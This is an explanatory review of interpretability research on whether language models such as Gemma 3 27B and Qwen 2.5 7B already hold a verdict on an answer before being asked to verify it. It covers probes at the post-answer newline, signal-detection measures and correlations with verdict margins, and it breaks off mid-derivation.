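# Does a language model judge its answer before or after it is asked to verify it?

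## The verification prompt and three accounts of when the verdict is formed

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. People use these models to check answers by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and taking its Yes or No as the verdict. A developer can then withhold an answer that the model rejects, or ask for a second attempt.

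It is not obvious when the model forms that verdict. By the time it reaches the request to verify, it has already processed the question and the answer, so it may have already judged whether the answer fits the question. The request would then only make it report that judgement. Alternatively, the model may start evaluating the answer only after the request, using the earlier text. Its output looks the same in either case, so researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally at each token.

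The practice of asking a model for the probability that its own answer is true comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The models first proposed answers to open-ended questions and then estimated "P(True)", the probability that a given answer is correct, with encouraging results across a range of tasks. The study examined how good these self-evaluations are, and the question of when a model forms its verdict came later.

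### The prompt, token by token

Much of the direct evidence on timing comes from a simple prompt. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, reports tests of two models with openly available weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, with 7 billion. Each model first answered trivia questions, typically in one to three tokens, and stated its confidence by choosing a phrase such as "Almost certain". The researchers then put the answer, without the confidence rating, into a new prompt. This prompt opens with "Question:" and the question, followed on the next line by "Your answer:" and the answer. After a line break, it gives the instruction "Verify your answer. Correct? (Output ONLY a single letter, Y/N):". The model's next token is its verdict.

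Both models are transformers, which hold a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and update it layer by layer. This vector has 5,376 numbers and passes through 62 layers in Gemma 3 27B, and has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers in Qwen 2.5 7B. Each layer adds to the vector twice, first with an attention step that brings in information from other positions, then with a feed-forward step that transforms what the position holds. The attention is causal, which means a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

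Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the answer on the second line is Sydney. At the question tokens, the vectors can hold information about the question but not about the answer. At the colon after "Your answer", the network may already predict an answer of its own, perhaps Canberra, because the final layer at every position is used to predict the next token. The last answer token is the first position where the question and the complete answer are both available, so it is the earliest point at which an evaluation of that answer could exist. But its vector also has to represent the answer itself, so if an experimenter damages that vector and verification fails, the cause may be the loss of the evaluation or just the loss of the word "Sydney".

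Kumaran and colleagues therefore concentrated on the post-answer newline, the line break between the answer and the verification instruction. At the last token of the prompt, the network converts the final-layer vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores for Y and N decide the verdict.

The post-answer newline owes most of its value to the fact that its state cannot depend on the instruction. Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and on its place in the sequence. Each layer then adds material from that position and from earlier ones, and from nowhere else. After any number ℓ of layers, then, the vector at position p is some function of the tokens up to p:

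h(p, ℓ) = f_ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, x_p)

Replacing the verification instruction with a request for a translation, or deleting it, does not change any number in the vector at the newline.

This whole argument depends on the order of the prompt. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, a study from the Korean institute KAIST, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also placed the judgement question after the answer. In one control, they moved the words that fix the response format (Yes/No, A/B and so on) to an earlier point in the prompt. A simple classifier could then tell from the state at the end of the answer which format the prompt had asked for, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the usual prompt, those words come after the answer, so the state at the end of the answer cannot contain any information about them.

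*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, explains that the network's computation is a function of the preceding tokens, so the state at the newline is the same whether the model has just generated the answer or an experimenter put it in the prompt. This holds only if all the text up to that point is identical. The text differs between the first and second phases of the verification experiment, because the first-phase prompt opened with instructions about answering and rating confidence. The state at the newline in the verification prompt therefore arises when the model processes its answer again in a new context, and is not left over from when the model wrote the answer.

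"Before the instruction" thus refers to position in the prompt, which limits where information can have come from. The order of the tokens need not match the order in which they are processed, since a computer can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Causal attention also doesn't prevent the model from anticipating a check. A line that begins "Your answer:" already makes some comment on the answer likely to follow, and training may have taught the network to prepare for one. A signal at the newline shows what the model computes without the instruction, but in a context that hints at a coming check.

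### Measuring the verdict

The verdict is a single letter, and the probabilities behind it show how decided it was. The verdict margin is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

at the last token of the prompt. A positive margin means Yes, a negative one No, and the distance from zero gives the strength. Because the margin is the logarithm of the odds, a margin of 2.3 corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Gemma's margins tend to be far more extreme. On a set of 1,000 trivia trials Kumaran and colleagues report a baseline of 14.2, which amounts to odds of more than a million to one in favour of Yes.

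P(True) is the margin expressed as a probability. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) pools the variants of "True" (with a capital, with a leading space) into one score, does the same for "False", and subtracts the "False" score from the "True" score to get the margin m. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−m) then converts m into a probability. Ranking answers by P(True) gives the same order as ranking them by the margin, because the function always increases with m.

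Researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score predicts a two-way outcome. When the outcome is whether an answer is right, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The answer log-probability, which is the mean log-probability the model gave to the answer's tokens while generating them, reaches 0.76 for Gemma's trivia answers. Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the AUROC does not depend on how common each outcome is. This helps where Yes verdicts greatly outnumber No verdicts.

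Studies compute AUROC against at least two targets: whether the answer is correct, and whether the model will say it is correct. These targets differ whenever the model accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and a score that predicts the verdict perfectly must reproduce those mistakes. A high AUROC for correctness is therefore weak evidence that a verdict already exists.

Kumaran and colleagues analyse the verdicts with two measures from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from bias. The theory assumes that every answer produces some internal level of apparent correctness, and that the model outputs Yes whenever this level exceeds a cut-off. It also assumes that the levels for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for right answers. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.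 The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages, so a negative c means that the cut-off is low and the model is inclined towards Yes.

Two observable rates are enough to compute both. Let H be the share of correct answers that receive a Yes, and F the share of incorrect answers that receive a Yes. Let z convert a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then

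d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, correctly answered 58.5% of 3,500 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of factual trivia. On verification, it answered Yes for 95.0% of its correct answers and 50.4% of its incorrect ones. Since z(0.950) is about 1.645 and z(0.504) is about 0.010, d' is 1.635 and c is −0.83, in line with the published values of 1.63 and −0.83. Qwen does no better than chance at recognizing its own errors, but its sensitivity is well above zero because it rarely rejects a correct answer. Under the equal-width assumption, a d' of 1.63 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88.

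Gemma 3 27B is more accurate than Qwen and more biased toward Yes. It answered 75.5% of 7,227 TriviaQA questions correctly, and said Yes to 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. Kumaran and colleagues report d' = 1.67 and c = −1.34. The rounded percentages would give 1.59 and −1.26, while the published values imply rates nearer 98.5% and 69%. The researchers also report that Gemma detects 30.8% of its errors, which is consistent with the 69% rate. Gemma and Qwen thus separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and differ mainly in their cut-off for saying Yes.

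Despite the d' of 1.67, Gemma's accuracy works out to only about 82%, compared with 75.5% for a rule that always outputs Yes. Roughly nine in ten of its verdicts are Yes, but the rare No is informative, since more than four in five fall on wrong answers. Some of the disagreement may also come from labeling errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answers counted as correct, and its decisions on the first answers agreed with exact string matching in 93.2% of cases.

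Gemma's bias towards Yes varies with the kind of question. In the MNLI dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma endorsed nearly all of its answers on the entailment and contradiction items, and the researchers analysed only the neutral ones. On those, it said Yes to 54.7% of its correct answers and 33.9% of its incorrect ones, which gives d' = 0.53 and c = 0.15. The cut-off is therefore close to the midpoint, unlike on trivia, and the sensitivity is about a third of its value there.

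Sensitivity and criterion may also arise at different places in the prompt. The model could finish evaluating the answer at the newline, but apply the cut-off that turns this evaluation into a Y or an N only at the end of the prompt.

### The three accounts and their predictions

In their earlier paper on verbal confidence, the confidence that a model states in words or numbers, Kumaran and colleagues set out two competing hypotheses. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence automatically as it produces the answer and stores it for later use. Yes/No verification needs a third possibility between these two, because a signal can exist early without yet being a verdict.

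On the **stored verdict** account, the model has already judged its answer before it reads the instruction, which only triggers the readout of that judgement. Kumaran and colleagues take this view in the error-detection paper. A classifier that uses only the newline state closely predicts the later verdict margin, and they conclude that the instruction "triggers a readout of this pre-existing signal". The stored judgement is very unlikely to be the letter Y, because nothing before the newline mentions Y or N. It would have to be something like the degree to which the answer seems right, which the model converts into a letter after reading the instruction.

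The stored state may not be specific to verification. In Kumaran's experiments, a model answered a question and later, in a separate prompt, either gave that answer to a fictitious user or abstained. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the state after the answer predicted this choice before any mention of abstaining, and it tracked the choice more closely than it tracked correctness. A state that bears on both a Yes/No check and a decision to abstain looks more like a general readiness to stand by an answer than a reply to one question. A defender of the stored verdict can accept this, but then more of the computation must happen when the model turns the stored state into a specific Yes or No.

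On the **partial preparation** account, the model computes cues early but combines them into a verdict only after the instruction. These cues might include how obscure the question is, whether the answer is the right kind of thing (a city, a year), or whether it matches the model's own top candidate. On the **fresh computation** account, the states before the instruction represent the question and the answer, and the model begins evaluating the answer only once it has processed the instruction.

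In all three accounts, the last token of the prompt gets information about the question and answer only through the vectors at earlier positions, as it must in a transformer. The accounts differ on what those vectors already contain.

To test this, researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier) to predict the verdict from activations before the instruction. They can also intervene on activations, either by patching (copying an activation from an intact run into a damaged one) or by ablation (replacing an activation with an uninformative average). Finally, they can keep the answer fixed and change the instruction.

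| Account | Decoding before the instruction | Restoring or erasing early activations | Changing the instruction, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored verdict | A probe predicts the verdict and its strength, mistakes included, about as well at the newline as at the end of the prompt | Restoring the early state revives the verdict after damage to the answer; erasing every copy abolishes it, even with the question and answer intact | Answers keep their ranking; only the output word or the cut-off changes |
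| Partial preparation | A probe beats guessing at the newline and improves clearly after the instruction | Restoring revives the verdict in part; erasing weakens it | Rankings overlap but shift with what the instruction asks |
| Fresh computation | A probe succeeds only as far as the content of question and answer gives the verdict away | Restoring the newline alone does nothing; erasing it does nothing while the answer tokens are intact | Each instruction starts its own evaluation; rankings agree where these evaluations draw on the same knowledge |

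These predictions are less clear-cut in practice, because a probe can predict a verdict using only the information that goes into it. If the model usually outputs No for answers to obscure questions, a probe that detects obscurity will predict many verdicts, even if the model has not yet evaluated the answer. Results on wrong answers alone are more informative, since a probe cannot succeed there merely by detecting that an answer is wrong.

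Erasure has a different weakness. The network may hold copies of the same signal at the last answer token and at the newline, so erasing the newline could change nothing even if the stored verdict account is true. Erasing the last answer token removes part of the answer, which should impair verification whichever account is true. A null result from erasing a single position is therefore only weak evidence against a stored verdict, while a successful restoration at the newline is hard to explain if the verdict is computed fresh.

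Changing the verification instruction seems to be the most direct test. Because attention is causal, the model's state at the newline before the instruction is the same whichever instruction follows, so any difference between two verdicts on the same answer must arise from the instruction onwards. The difference may be in how the model evaluates the answer or only in how it expresses that evaluation. Phalod kept each model's chosen answer and changed only the verification prompt, from a plain question about correctness to a request to audit the answer. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC of P(True) for correctness was 0.548 with the plain wording and 0.620 with the audit wording. The audit wording may have led to a better check, or it may have led the model to express a stored judgement with less noise, and output scores cannot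 distinguish between these explanations.

Jang and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these accounts. They asked open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether an answer was correct, then whether the same answer was incorrect. In other versions, they reversed the code so that No meant correct. Across fourteen combinations of model and dataset, the verdicts' AUROC for correctness dropped from 0.788 under the ordinary question to 0.665 under the negated one, and to 0.617 when No meant correct. Yet a linear probe fitted to the models' states just before the output, under each changed instruction, still reached 0.805 in both cases. Those states therefore contained information about correctness that the models failed to express in their verdicts.

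They also trained a readout on the models' ordinary Yes/No verdicts, removed the directions that vary with the instruction, and applied the readout under the negated question. Where the two verdicts on an answer disagreed, it still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The differently worded verdicts seem to reflect one judgement, which rules out the strongest form of fresh computation, in which every wording produces an unrelated evaluation. The result doesn't show when that judgement is formed, because the researchers took these readings just before the verdict, and a model that repeated the same evaluation under each instruction would give the same result.

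Their comparison of positions bears more directly on timing. A linear readout of correctness scored 0.741 at the last answer token, 0.812 after the judgement question and 0.818 immediately before the verdict. The last score was higher than the first in all fourteen combinations. About three quarters of the final advantage over guessing is thus available before the model has processed any request to judge. When the researchers applied the direction that worked at the answer to the two later positions, it scored only 0.703 and 0.730, so the gain does not come simply from the signal growing stronger along that direction.

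This pattern fits the partial preparation account best, but it doesn't rule out the stored verdict account. The readout predicts whether answers are correct by the benchmark, not which verdict the model will give. The early reading comes from the final layer at the last answer token, where the network is preparing to predict the next token. A middle layer at the newline after the answer could well hold more information. A linear readout also finds only information that can be decoded linearly. The rise after the question may therefore reflect either new evaluation or the network rearranging an evaluation it had already made.

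## What can be decoded before the instruction to verify

To test for a stored verdict, a probe has to predict whether the model will output Yes or No, using only activations that precede the instruction. Kumaran and colleagues trained such probes in their error-detection study. They used activations from the middle and late layers, at both the last answer token and the newline after the answer.

### Building the probe

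The probe is a logistic regression. It takes the residual-stream vector at one position and one layer, 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 27B, and outputs a probability that the verdict will be Yes. Before fitting it, the researchers rescaled each of these numbers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across trials (z-scoring), so that none dominates merely because its range is large. If z is the rescaled vector, w a list of weights and b a constant, the probe computes

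p(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where w·z multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.

Fitting finds the weights that make the observed verdicts most probable. With 5,376 weights and about 5,800 training trials, a linear classifier could separate nearly any labeling of those trials into Yes and No, even a random one, and would then fail on new trials. Kumaran and colleagues therefore added L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They made the penalty heavy by setting C, the inverse of its strength, to 0.001. They also used five-fold cross-validation to score the probe only on trials left out of the fitting. They divided the trials into five parts with equal shares of Yes and No, fitted the probe on four parts, used it to score the fifth, and repeated this until every trial had a score.

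Fitting uses the verdicts as labels, so the probe's weights depend on information from after the instruction. But on a new trial, the probe's input comes entirely from before the instruction. If the probe predicts the verdict correctly, the state at the newline must contain information correlated with the verdict, though this need not be a judgement.

### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

On 7,223 TriviaQA trials, the probe at the newline in layer 30, about halfway up the network, predicts Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. For comparison, a regression on the answer's log-probability, the confidence Gemma stated when it answered, and whether the answer was correct reaches 0.908. Alone, these predictors reach 0.665, 0.800 and 0.843, respectively. This baseline is demanding because it uses correctness, which comes from the answer key. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.865 for a regression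 on the same three predictors, so the baseline is a little uncertain, but the probe is well above both values.

Correctness alone is a good predictor of whether Gemma will accept an answer, so the wrong answers are the better test. On the 1,764 wrong answers, the probe at the newline reaches 0.958 and the baseline falls to 0.715. Kumaran and colleagues also report a lower figure, 0.892, for how well the layer-30 probe scores separate the errors that Gemma flags from those it accepts, and they do not explain the difference. They compare probe weights separately for all trials and for errors, which suggests that they fitted one probe to the errors alone. The 0.958 may come from that probe, and the 0.892 from one fitted to all trials, whose weights also reflect the easier contrast between right and wrong answers. Both figures are far higher than those achieved with Gemma's stated confidence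 and log-probabilities.

Only about 9% of Gemma's verdicts are "No". It flagged 540 of its 1,764 errors and rejected roughly a hundred of its 5,459 correct answers. This share does not affect the AUROC, but it does affect the probe's practical value. If the scores for "Yes" and "No" verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 90% of the "No" verdicts also catches about 3.4% of the "Yes" verdicts, or more than 220 trials. Over a quarter of the trials the probe marks as "No" would then be "Yes" verdicts. The small number of rejected correct answers also leaves little evidence on whether the probe anticipates that kind of mistake.

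### Positions and controls

Kumaran and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe at four positions and compared them layer by layer. At the third token of the question, which served as a control, the probe never improves on the behavioural baseline. At the newline, it beats the baseline in the middle and upper layers. The last answer token is also informative, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the probe does about as well there as at the newline. A probe at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the verdict, predicts about as well as one at the newline. So do probes at several tokens inside the instruction, but restoring the state at the instruction tokens the researchers tested did not repair a damaged verdict.

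The stored verdict account predicts this flat profile from the newline to the end of the prompt. The last token has an advantage in this comparison, because the scores for Y and N are weighted sums of its normalized final-layer vector, so one fixed direction in that vector gives the verdict exactly. The newline still reaches an AUROC of 0.986, so the instruction can add almost nothing to the ranking of trials. AUROC measures only that ranking, not where the model sets its cut-off. Jang and colleagues found a rise after the judgement question, but this need not conflict with the flat profile, because their readout predicted correctness rather than the verdict.

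The control at the third question token shows that the method does not find a verdict in just any activation. But the activation there reflects only the first few tokens of the prompt, so this control cannot show how well the whole question predicts the verdict. To test the effect of wording, the researchers described each trial by 202 surface features: 100 weighted word frequencies for the question, 100 for the answer, and the two lengths. A regression on these features predicts the verdict with an AUROC of 0.564, barely above chance, and adding them to the behavioural baseline does not improve it. Length and common words therefore do not explain the result. However, a hundred word frequencies describe a trivia question only crudely and could miss subtler cues, such as how famous a person is.

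### Another model, another task and supplied answers

The result holds beyond Gemma's own trivia answers. The table gives the AUROC for the verdict in each setting, using layer 30 in Gemma and layer 20 in Qwen. The shares of No verdicts follow from the published response rates. For MNLI and the foils, the baseline is stated confidence.

| Setting | Trials | No verdicts | Behavioural baseline | Probe at the newline |
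|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA, all | 7,223 | about 9% | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA, errors | 1,764 | 31% | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA, all | 3,500 | 24% | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA, errors | 1,452 | 50% | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Gemma, neutral MNLI items, all | 3,395 | 54% | 0.534 | 0.868 |
| Gemma, neutral MNLI items, errors | about 1,380 | 66% | 0.567 | 0.813 |
| Gemma, hard foils | 1,924 | 69% | 0.879 | 0.981 |
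| Gemma, easy foils | 1,924 | 89% | 0.827 | 0.985 |
| Gemma, unrelated foils | 1,929 | 98% | 0.771 | 0.995 |

Qwen's errors are a particularly clear test because its verdicts on them split almost evenly and the baseline is weak. On MNLI, Gemma's stated confidence barely predicts its verdicts, but the newline predicts them fairly well. The control position scores 0.503.

For each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers, or foils: one hard (plausible and of the right kind), one easy (related in topic but clearly wrong) and one unrelated (from another domain). The prompt introduced each as "The candidate's answer". Gemma had accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, but it accepted 31% of the hard foils, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its d' rose from 1.78 for its own answers to 2.57, 3.07 and 5.08 for the hard, easy and unrelated foils,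 while the criterion moved from −1.14 to −0.14, close to neutral. The highest d' is imprecise because small differences in rates near 0 or 1 change d' a lot. With 2% false Yes verdicts, a hit rate of 97% gives a d' of 3.9 and a hit rate of 99.9% gives 5.1.

Since the foils are wrong by construction, a probe cannot predict the verdicts on them by detecting correctness. But the 0.995 for unrelated foils rests on only about 40 Yes verdicts. Gemma can presumably reject a plausible foil more easily when it can answer the question correctly, so a probe that detected this ability would predict many verdicts even if Gemma had not evaluated the foil. The probes were also specific to their conditions. One fitted on Gemma's own answers predicts its verdicts on easy foils with an AUROC of only 0.84.

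### Transfer between tasks

If the network had one general direction for the verdict, a probe fitted on one task should work on another. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA and MNLI, and only the MNLI probe transferred well. It predicts TriviaQA verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, higher than its 0.868 on MNLI itself, while the TriviaQA probe has an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI. On errors alone, the cross-task AUROCs are 0.897 for the MNLI probe and 0.573 for the TriviaQA probe. The cosine between the two probes' weights is 0.132, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

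They suggest that the MNLI probe captures a general evaluative feature that is also present on trivia, while the TriviaQA probe is too specific to its task. This seems reasonable, because a probe fitted on trivia will give weight to anything that helps there, including cues with no counterpart in MNLI. But two probes with quite different weights both predict TriviaQA verdicts with an AUROC above 0.93, so it is misleading to speak of a single verdict direction even within one task. The evidence supports a decodable signal on both tasks, which different directions can pick up.

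Results on correctness are similar. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correctness on three question sets in five models, and finds no cosine similarity above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in absolute value. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), a probe restricted to combinations of other tasks' directions performs worse than one fitted freely to the target task. How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe for Llama keeps 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common class when applied to new datasets, whereas the probes for Gemma and Qwen lose theirs entirely.

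### Truth at the end of a statement

Before anyone probed for verdicts at the newline, researchers had found evaluative information just after a piece of text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by the words "This statement is:". They copied activations from a run in which the statement was true, with Toronto in place of Chicago, into the run in which it was false, one position and one layer at a time. They then measured the change in log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Copying had a strong effect at the city name and near the output, as expected, but also at the statement's last token and the full stop after it.

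Marks and Tegmark's prompt began with two solved examples, which could have led the model to predict that a judgement would follow. They then plotted the activations without the examples, and true and false statements still separated clearly at the full stop in the larger models. They preferred the full stop to the last word because the main differences between activations at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Kumaran and colleagues prefer the newline for much the same reason.

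This work concerns the truth of statements that the models very likely know to be true or false, so truth and the model's verdict nearly coincide. The result therefore can't show whether the state at the full stop matches the model's verdict when the model is wrong. It does support the idea that a model evaluates a statement without being asked to. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training might produce this. In the text used to train its one-layer toy transformer, true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones and false alongside false, so separating the two helps the network predict the text that follows.

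### Signals about the question

Some of what a probe finds at the newline may have been there before the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of the question. They then let the model answer and averaged the vectors separately for questions with right and wrong answers. The direction

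w = μ_correct − μ_incorrect

gives a forecast: the further a new question's vector lies along w, the likelier a correct answer. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of this forecast ranges from 0.734 to 0.826 across the models. The trivia direction also works on other factual questions without refitting, with values of 0.732 to 0.880 for the country in which a city lies and 0.680 to 0.825 for people's birth years. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tend to lie at the low extreme.

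The forecast fails on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where the trivia direction scores between 0.499 and 0.601. The same direction scores 0.782 to 0.858 on plain sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty seems to lie in problems that take several steps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead present it as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness. Part of the failure is that the trivia direction transfers poorly, since directions fitted on GSM8K itself classify its problems with an accuracy of about two thirds, compared with one half for the trivia direction.

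As a baseline, they also trained a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the question text, without access to the answering model's activations. On TriviaQA it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.759 to 0.852, better than the activation direction for five of the six models. The text of a trivia question is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. Kumaran and colleagues' surface-text control, which used word frequencies and lengths, reached 0.564. A richer description of the text could probably predict more, though they were predicting the verdict rather than correctness, and their sample was smaller.

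A signal about the question, such as whether the model can answer it, has the same value whichever answer follows. If a model can reliably name the capital of Australia, this signal is high at the end of the question and stays high whether the next line gives Canberra or Sydney, whereas a verdict on the answer has to differ between the two. When every question appears only with the model's own answer, the two signals are hard to tell apart, because on topics where a model is accurate, it also tends to accept its answers.

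In the earlier paper on verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues predicted the confidence Gemma would later state from its activations at the colon just before the answer and at the newline after it. Activations at the colon explain about 20% of the variation in stated confidence and those at the newline about 75%, so most of the decodable signal appears only once the answer is there. Gemma's responses to the foils support this. Each question appeared with a foil of every grade, yet Gemma accepts 31% of the hard foils and only 2% of the unrelated ones. A signal about the question alone could not produce that difference.

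### The comparison with topic knowledge

Kumaran and colleagues also measured topic knowledge directly, using P(IK), or "the probability that I know", an idea from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For each question, they sampled 20 answers from Gemma and used the share that was correct as P(IK). They then trained one probe to predict P(IK) and another to predict the verdict, both in layer 30. They found a cosine similarity of 0.007 between the two probes' weights and concluded that the verdict signal is "geometrically independent" of what the model knows about the topic.

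A cosine this small is what chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions have a cosine that typically lies within about 0.014 of zero. By the same standard, the 0.132 between the TriviaQA and MNLI probes is small but clearly more than chance. Yet a cosine compares two sets of weights, and the question is whether two signals are related. For two probes with weights u and v, the correlation between their scores is

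r = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vector vary together. This equals the cosine if the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Z-scoring makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations in place. Suppose two of the numbers are near copies of each other, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. Their weights have a cosine of zero, but their scores are almost identical. Something like this must happen in the transfer experiment, where the MNLI probe predicts TriviaQA verdicts very well despite having a cosine of only 0.132 with the TriviaQA probe.

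Another problem is that a probe's weights both detect a feature and cancel other features that would interfere with the reading. In an idealized case with unlimited data and the same covariance Σ in both classes, the weights of a logistic regression are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_Yes − μ_No), which can point in a very different direction from the difference between the class averages, μ_Yes − μ_No. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found this mismatch in their L2-regularized probes and therefore built their directions from class averages. A heavy penalty pulls the weights towards the difference between the averages, so the mismatch may be smaller with C = 0.001, but nobody has reported how much smaller.

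Marks and Tegmark fitted a logistic regression and a difference of averages to the same statements about cities, then tested both on statements about Spanish words. The two methods classified these statements about equally well. But when the researchers shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the direction each method found, to make the model treat false statements as true, the difference of averages achieved 77% of the full effect and the logistic regression 13%.

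The near-zero cosine is therefore weak evidence that the verdict signal is independent of topic knowledge. A better test would correlate the scores of the two probes, or check how well the newline predicts the verdict among questions with the same P(IK). Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar test, but predicted whether Gemma would change its answer on a second attempt. Using P(IK), stated confidence, the answer log-probability and the verdict itself, they obtained an AUROC of 0.919. Adding the newline score raised it to 0.958, so the score contains information that neither topic knowledge nor the final Yes or No provides.

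## How the probe score relates to the later Yes and No log-probabilities

A probe can predict whether the verdict will be Yes or No without tracking how strongly the model will favor that verdict. Kumaran and colleagues therefore correlated the newline probe's score with Gemma's verdict margin and with three other measures of the same answers.

The comparison uses w·z + b, the probe's output before the logistic function turns it into a probability. This is the probe's estimate of the log-odds of a Yes, and the margin is Gemma's own log-odds, so the two are on the same kind of scale. Pearson's r measures how close their relation is to a straight line. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear prediction from the other explains.

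| Measure | r, all 7,223 trials | Shared variance | r, 1,764 wrong answers | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict margin | 0.91 | 83% | 0.83 | 69% |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 36% | 0.60 | 36% |
| Correctness | 0.46 | 21% | does not vary | – |
| Answer log-probability | 0.21 | 4% | 0.02 | under 1% |

Qwen 2.5 7B gives nearly the same result for the margin, with r = 0.909. Kumaran and colleagues also used ridge regression, which predicts the margin directly as a continuous quantity. It finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

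Σᵢ (mᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where mᵢ is the margin on trial i, zᵢ is the rescaled newline vector, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. In Gemma, the correlation between predicted and actual margins rises sharply in the middle layers, and the newline does better than the other positions.

The score leaves 17% of the variance in the margin unexplained across all trials, and 31% among the wrong answers. Predicting the margin from the score typically misses by about 0.4 standard deviations overall and 0.56 among the wrong answers. None of this is sampling noise in the output, because the network computes the margin deterministically. The newline may hold information that a linear probe at one layer misses, or the last answer token may hold information that the newline lacks. The network may also continue evaluating the answer after the instruction. The correlation can't show how much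 each contributes.

### From correlation to an early verdict

Kumaran and colleagues infer from the correlation of 0.91 that the verdict is "not computed de novo" when the model reaches the verification prompt. They are right that the activations cannot depend on the instruction and that the score closely tracks the margin. But their inference also assumes that a state that predicts the margin this well must already contain the judgement, and that assumption is open to doubt.

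The order of the correlations is only weak evidence about what the newline activations encode, because it partly follows from the method. The researchers fitted the probe to the verdicts, and the verdict is the sign of the margin between the Yes and No log-probabilities, so a successful probe will naturally correlate more with the margin than with confidence or correctness. The earlier paper on verbal confidence used newline activations to predict stated confidence directly and explained about 75% of its variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The verdict probe's correlation with confidence is only 0.60. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 0.60 reflects what the probe was fitted to more than how much information about confidence the newline activations contain.

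The correlation with correctness, 0.46, is also hard to compare with the others because a continuous score cannot correlate perfectly with a right/wrong label. If the scores followed a bell curve and 75.5% of answers were right, even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would reach a correlation of only about 0.73. Given that maximum, the gap between 0.46 and the 0.60 for stated confidence looks smaller.

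The size of the correlation with the margin is more informative than its rank, because the probe learned only from Yes and No labels, which don't show how strong a verdict is. But it is unclear how much of the 0.91 correlation reflects strength. If Gemma's margins formed two tight clusters, one for Yes and one for No, a score that separated the clusters would correlate strongly with the margin without tracking strength within either. If the margins instead followed a single bell curve with 9% of them below zero, a score that marked only their sign would have a correlation of about 0.57. The correlation among Yes verdicts alone would show how well the score tracks strength, but the paper does not report it.

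### Why a constant instruction makes prediction easy

Every trial uses the same verification instruction. Write q for the question, a for the answer and v for the instruction. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the margin is some function F(q, a, v), because the network is deterministic. Since v never changes, this reduces to

m = F(q, a, v) = G(q, a)

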